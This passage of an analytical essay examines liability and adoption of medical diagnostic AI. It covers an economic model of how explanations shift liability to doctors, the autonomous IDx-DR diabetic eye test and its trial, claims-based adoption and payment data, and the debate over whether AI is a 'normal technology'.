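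A doctor can still check the written reasoning as an argument. If it includes a claim that the patient's potassium is high, she can look up the result. She should not treat the reasoning as a record of why the software gave its advice. The Quebec arbitrator's award had a similar defect if, as he said, he decided the case first and had software add the authorities afterwards.

### How explanations shift liability

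*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that opaque software encourages defensive medicine, meaning care that protects the doctor from lawsuits more than it helps the patient. The main players are a doctor, who wants to minimise her expected liability, and the software's maker, who may share that liability. The software is correct with probability p, and a doctor who bears full responsibility for an error loses L.

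The first version of the software, the "Oracle", gives no reasons. If the doctor follows it and it is wrong, she pays only a share of L, because she can blame the maker. Call that share s. If she rejects it and it was right, she pays all of L. Her expected costs are:

- following the software: (1 − p) × s × L
- rejecting the software: p × L

Following the system is cheaper for the doctor whenever p is above s/(1 + s). This threshold is one in three if she would pay half the damages, and one in five if she would pay a quarter. Wei and colleagues conclude that the doctor's safest strategy is to follow any system accurate enough for a regulator to approve.

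That conclusion is too strong, because p is an average and a doctor also knows things about her patient. A system that is right 90% of the time may be very unlikely to be right about a patient whose history it never received. If p instead means the chance that the software is right about this patient, the model implies that a doctor who would pay half the damages follows the software whenever she puts that chance above one in three. When she puts it between one in three and one in two, she practices defensive medicine, because she follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

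The second version, the "AI Colleague", explains itself as a human colleague would. The doctor can now be expected to spot mistakes, so she bears all of L for any error. She can agree every time or assess each case. Wei and colleagues assume that her chance of catching a mistake is k × p × E, where k is her diligence and E is the quality of the explanation, each at most 1. Her chance of wrongly rejecting good advice is (1 − k) × (1 − p × E).

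For software that is right 70% of the time, assessing each case reduces the doctor's liability only if her diligence exceeds a threshold that depends on the explanation:

| Quality of explanation (E) | Diligence needed (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 |

With perfect explanations, a doctor whose diligence is 0.8 would catch 56% of the software's mistakes and wrongly reject 6% of its good advice. The error rate would fall from 30% to about 17%. Wei and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider explanations as well as accuracy when they certify diagnostic software.

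The model's most important assumption is that better explanations help doctors catch errors. In the experiments with doctors, they mostly did not. If an explanation persuades a court that the doctor should have noticed a mistake but does not help her notice it, patients get the same care and the doctor pays more. Even if explanations do help, she may prefer the Oracle. If the maker pays half the damages, following the Oracle costs her an average of 15% of L, compared with about 17% for the AI Colleague.

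The maker has the opposite incentive. An explanation shifts liability to the doctor, so a maker might add one even without evidence that it is useful. Wei and colleagues would hold the maker liable if the explanation did not match how the software reached its conclusion and a careful doctor could not have known. This rule is sensible, but the research on language models suggests that mismatches may be common and hard to prove. Before courts blame a doctor for accepting wrong advice, they should also ask the maker for evidence that its explanations helped doctors to reject such advice.

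### Reasons for checking, contesting and assigning fault

Before acting on the software's advice, a doctor needs facts she can verify, including what information the software used, what was missing, which guideline it applied, and how often it is wrong about similar patients. The AMA endorsed something close to this at its 2026 annual meeting. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that the AMA wants doctors to have enough information for sound decisions, which may include the sources behind the advice and the strength of the evidence. When the software cannot give reasons that a doctor can verify, as with most X-rays, reading the film before seeing the software's result and knowing its error rate protect her better.

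A patient contesting a decision needs to know which facts and which rule counted against her, and what would have changed the result. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test. Knowing that its PxDx system had compared his diagnosis with a list, and which diagnoses on the list would have justified the test, would have helped him more than understanding the system's code. The AMA wants insurers' disclosures about their tools to go to patients as well as doctors, and to include each tool's version history. The insurer should also have to show that a stated reason made a difference, by running the case again without it.

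To assign fault, a court needs the software's log, the results of tests on similar patients and, if possible, a working copy of the software. It can then establish whether the software had a defect, whether the hospital knew about it, and whether the doctor had a fair chance to notice it, even if nobody can explain the model's inner workings. The court should treat the software's explanation mainly as evidence of what the doctor saw. A false but convincing explanation is a reason to blame the doctor less and the maker more.

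## An eye test whose maker accepts liability, and what else slows adoption

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine, and its maker reportedly accepts liability for the results. If unsettled liability were the main obstacle to adopting autonomous systems, American clinics should have adopted this one quickly.

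### How the test works

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, most effectively if they find it early. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). IDx-DR lets them have the examination at their usual doctor's clinic.

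A member of the clinic's staff takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. Within seconds, one algorithm checks their focus, exposure, colour and coverage, so the operator knows whether to retake a picture or give the patient drops to widen the pupils. A second algorithm has a separate detector for each typical sign of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A further program combines the findings to determine whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes how the system in Germany sorts patients into four grades, from no disease to severe.

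The maker locked the software before the trial, so it could not learn from the patients. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The clinics' existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers took wider images and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The table compares the centre's grading with the system's result for the 819 people who had both.

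| Specialist grading | System found disease | System found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, the system detected 87.2% of the people with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against goals of 85% and 82.5%. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, so its misses were mostly less urgent cases. However, 40 people had no complete specialist grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its detection rate would have been 80.7%.

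Abràmoff and colleagues mention earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected between 33% and 73% of cases. Those studies involved different patients, so the trial does not show that the system is better than an eye doctor. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, now called Digital Diagnostics.

### What the maker's promise covers

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the manufacturer, not the clinician, assumes contractual liability for the system, and calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The trade magazine DAIC reports that the company bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients. In Digital Diagnostics' *Newly published ethical guidelines for when a computer makes a clinical diagnosis* (2020), Abràmoff called safety, equity and liability key to making the public comfortable with autonomous AI.

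The maker's promise to accept liability may have limits. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, notes that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm that its own staff cause. It is unclear whether the contracts for IDx-DR contain such terms.

A clinic also keeps some duties whatever the contract says. It has to take proper photographs, use the test only on adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and tell patients who test positive to see a specialist. The test also does not look for other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had a sign that can indicate glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. If one of the six later lost their sight to glaucoma, the maker could reply that it had never offered to test for that disease.

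Accepting liability is also unusually low-risk for the maker of this eye test, because a patient whose disease the system misses should have another test a year later, often before losing any sight. If the system misses 13% of cases each time and the two results are independent, it will miss about 1.7% twice in a row. The true figure could be higher because the system may miss the same faint damage twice, or lower because the disease tends to become easier to see. The woman with the missed tumour had no such second chance, because her cancer had spread within fourteen months. Makers of software for X-rays or emergency triage may therefore refuse to accept the same liability, even if clinics would welcome it.

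### How often clinics use it

Since January 2021, American clinics have billed for autonomous retinal tests under a separate code, so researchers can count them in insurance claims. Because the code also covers rival products such as EyeArt, the counts overstate the use of IDx-DR.

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims for codes specific to AI. The FDA had approved more than 500 AI devices by then, but only those for coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy had passed 10,000 claims. By that measure, the eye test was one of the most widely used medical AI products in the country. Wu and colleagues also found that AI use was much more likely in richer, metropolitan areas and those with academic medical centres, although people far from a specialist may have the most to gain.

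The test looks much less successful when measured by the share of patients who get it. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that only 0.09% of nearly five million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations had an AI eye test between 2021 and 2023. The yearly rate barely rose, from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients, while the use of ordinary remote imaging, in which a person elsewhere reads the photographs, nearly tripled.

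Both services need a camera, an operator and a few minutes of the patient's time, so those needs cannot explain why only one service grew. Clinics may have trusted a human reader more, or already had a contract with a reading service. The AI figures may also depend on a few organisations, since more than 80% of the patients who had the AI test were in the South.

More than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. At the 2023 rate, they would have had roughly 18,000 AI eye tests a year. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. Even if those clinics did all 18,000 tests, each would have averaged about 18 a year, or one every three weeks. The test and clinic figures come from different years, and the hospitals in the study may not be typical, but the figures suggest that many clinics with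 the system seldom use it. Fear of liability better explains why a clinic wouldn't buy the system than why a clinic that has it would leave it idle.

Later publications show rapid growth in AI services overall but give no separate recent figure for the eye test. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted 14,133 AI services among 16 million patients between 2018 and 2023. Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan accounted for 10,575 of them, so at most 3,558 were eye tests. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that Medicare claims for AI services rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023. A Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads heart tracings may explain part of that increase.

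*AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026) has the latest figures, based on a national sample of claims. The number of patients who received any of 21 kinds of AI service in a month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025.

### Payment and the work involved

Insurers cover the eye test widely but pay little for it. Pajerowski calls its code arguably the most widely adopted of the 21 in insurers' contracts. More than 200,000 provider organisations have agreed prices for AI services with at least one of four large insurers, but only about 1,000 providers a month billed for any such service in the claims sample. The sample misses many claims, so the real gap is smaller, but an agreed price is not enough to make a clinic offer a test.

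Medicare's payment for the test has varied. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* reports that when Medicare's regional contractors first set prices, several agreed to the $54.51 that eye doctors had recommended, but another declined. The national Medicare payment was $45.75 in 2023, and Eyes On Eyecare (2025) gives a later national figure of $40.28.

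A small difference in price can decide whether the test pays for itself. Suppose a camera costs a clinic $3,000 a year, and each test costs $25 for the software and $6 in staff time. If the clinic is paid $54.51 a test, it covers its costs with 128 tests a year, but at $40.28 it needs 324. A practice that tests 200 patients a year would make money at the higher price and lose money at the lower one, regardless of how accurate the system was or who bore the liability.

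The AI test may save patients and insurers far more than it earns the clinic. Robeznieks's early profile of Abràmoff, *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, puts the cost of screening at $220 by a specialist and $30 to $50 by IDx-DR. The clinic that buys the camera does not receive the difference, though an insurer may pay it a bonus for examining more of its diabetic patients. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that a widely used American measure of care quality now counts the AI examination.

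The heart-scan software that dominates the count by Zhang and colleagues belongs to one of the best-paid groups of AI services, with typical prices reaching about $1,000. This fits the idea that payment drives adoption, but the heart-scan software and the eye test also differ in other ways. The heart-scan billing codes are more than two years older than the eye test's, and a doctor still decides what to do about the heart-scan result.

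The eye test also takes more work than its name suggests. In the pivotal trial, 65% of people needed only one set of photographs, but nearly a quarter needed at least three further attempts, and a similar share needed eye drops. The drops take time to work, and a busy clinic may have no spare room for patients to wait in. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a similar system from another developer, used in Thailand, rejected 8% to 39% of images as too poor to read, and that slow internet connections disrupted the work.

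Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 18 studies from ten countries. Among healthcare system factors, clinical efficiency came up most often. Clinics also have to connect the test to their electronic records. Abràmoff calls this "relatively simple", since it takes one message for the order and one for the result, but a small practice may have nobody to set it up.

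### Accuracy at new sites, and benefit to patients

A clinic cannot assume that an approved system will work equally well on its own patients. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven systems on images from 23,724 American veterans. The best detected 86% of the patients who needed a referral and the worst only 51%. The researchers did not name the products, so a clinic could not use the results to avoid the worst one.

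An English comparison of eight named systems gave more encouraging results. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced retinopathy, and their accuracy was mostly consistent across ethnic groups. But they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy patients, depending on the system. If England's national programme used the best system to filter its 2.2 million annual screenings, human graders could skip about 1.7 million of them, compared with only 572,000 with the worst system. A maker's promise to compensate patients for missed disease would not cover the cost of false alarms.

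These results complicate the claim that responsibility limits autonomous systems more than capability does. A system that performs well in its maker's trial may still not be capable enough for a clinic with older cameras or different patients. A clinic that hesitates for that reason is worried about capability, even if a regulator has approved the product.

There is strong evidence that AI testing gets patients examined. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared an AI examination at the clinic with the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), a study of 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins, linked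 AI screening with more at-risk patients reaching specialist care. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that patients were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment after AI-supported screening.

Attending an appointment does not show that a patient will keep their sight, however. Retinopathy develops over years, so a trial would need many patients and a long time to show that AI prevents blindness. Estimates of the test's value therefore depend on economic models, and *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* warns that these models lack real-world data, such as how many patients attend follow-up. An insurer could reasonably want better evidence before raising the payment.

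England's screening programme also achieves a lot without AI. It invites people with diabetes to have their eyes photographed, and about 83% take part. Trained people grade the photographs. By 2010, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there. The United States has no national programme of this kind, so each clinic must decide whether to buy a camera and follow up with its patients.

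Scotland has used automated software to sort retinal images since 2011. England has not adopted it widely, although it could save the health service an estimated £8 million to £10 million a year. Liability is unlikely to explain the difference, because both countries have public health services that pay compensation when their staff are negligent.

### Doctors, licences and patients

The AI test replaces some of eye specialists' routine examinations, yet the American Academy of Ophthalmology has objected to low payments for it, arguing that they would limit access to care, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*. The academy's members have a financial interest in the test, since they too can bill for it and positive results bring them patients. In the study that Hutton describes, 7.7% of people who had the AI test later had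 a detailed retinal scan, compared with 5.5% after ordinary remote imaging. Radiologists have more to lose from software that reports on normal X-rays, because it would take paid work from them without bringing them any in return.

Licensing law does not block the eye test, because the FDA has authorised it and a health professional orders it. Doctronic's software, by contrast, could not renew prescriptions until Utah waived the law. The American Diabetes Association has supported autonomous AI for this eye examination since 2020, which should reassure doctors who worry about departing from the standard of care. Licensing slows adoption far more in legal services, where most American states would not allow a firm like Garfield to open.

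Retinal Physician cites surveys in England and in poorer countries in which patients and staff supported AI screening as long as humans kept some oversight. Patients may be less cautious in practice, since everyone in the AI group of the youth trial completed the examination. But those families had volunteered for a study of AI, and other patients may be warier.

### A European system for chest X-rays

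The European Union has approved a system much closer to the missed-tumour example. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, identifies normal chest X-rays and writes their reports without a radiologist, as Saenz and colleagues describe. If it cleared a film with a visible tumour, no radiologist would have read that film.

Approval does not make the maker liable for every such error. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that under EU law, liability does not increase with the autonomy that a maker declares for its device. The patient would have to rely on the ordinary rules, under which the maker is liable for injuries caused by a defect and the hospital is liable for its own negligence. EU device law also requires the maker to have enough financial cover for claims over defects, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

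This leaves the patient worse off than she would be under a contract in which the maker accepts liability for wrong results, because she still has to prove a defect or negligence. A hospital that wants more certainty could ask Oxipit to accept liability, as the maker of IDx-DR does. If Oxipit or its insurer charged very little for this, that would be some evidence that people with money at stake expect few serious errors.

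### Whether adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect long delays wherever mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of an AI method from innovation, which turns the method into products. It also distinguishes adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product, from diffusion, the product's spread through society, which may require changes to organisations, norms and laws. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion.

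According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take decades for AI to transform most fields. One of their reasons is safety, since systems that predict conditions such as sepsis often fail in real hospitals. Another is unusual situations, which have delayed self-driving cars. The eye test fits their account. It had a successful trial, a regulator's approval, a maker willing to accept liability and a payment code, but its use did not grow between 2021 and 2023. Their argument does not make responsibility the main obstacle, though, because a sepsis tool that fails on the ward lacks a capability it needs there, however well it did in development.

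*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use the point to minimise AI's impact. That criticism has some merit in medicine and law, because insurance claims record only services with their own billing codes, which excludes uses such as a doctor asking a chatbot about a drug interaction or a lawyer drafting a letter with one.

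Such assistive use has spread fast, reaching 81% of American doctors by 2026 and 30% of lawyers by 2024. The lawyers' figure is too old to show whether they have since caught up. Pajerowski notes that in the AMA's 2026 survey, more than 75% of doctors thought AI tools could improve their care of patients, but 40% were both excited and concerned.

Law has almost no autonomous use of AI, because Garfield's clients approve each step and a human arbitrator signs each of the American Arbitration Association's awards. In medicine, regulators' approvals have grown much faster than use. The FDA had authorised just over 500 AI devices in 2023 and 1,430 by April 2026, but only three of the autonomous eye tests have its clearance.

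Adoption of the eye test was therefore slow, at least up to 2023, while adoption of AI that advises doctors and lawyers has not been. Use of the eye test may have grown faster since then. The number of patients in Pajerowski's sample has been doubling about every 16 months, though most of the services the sample covers are not autonomous. If use of AI eye tests grew at that pace from its 2023 rate, half of Americans with diabetes would be having one each year by about 2036.
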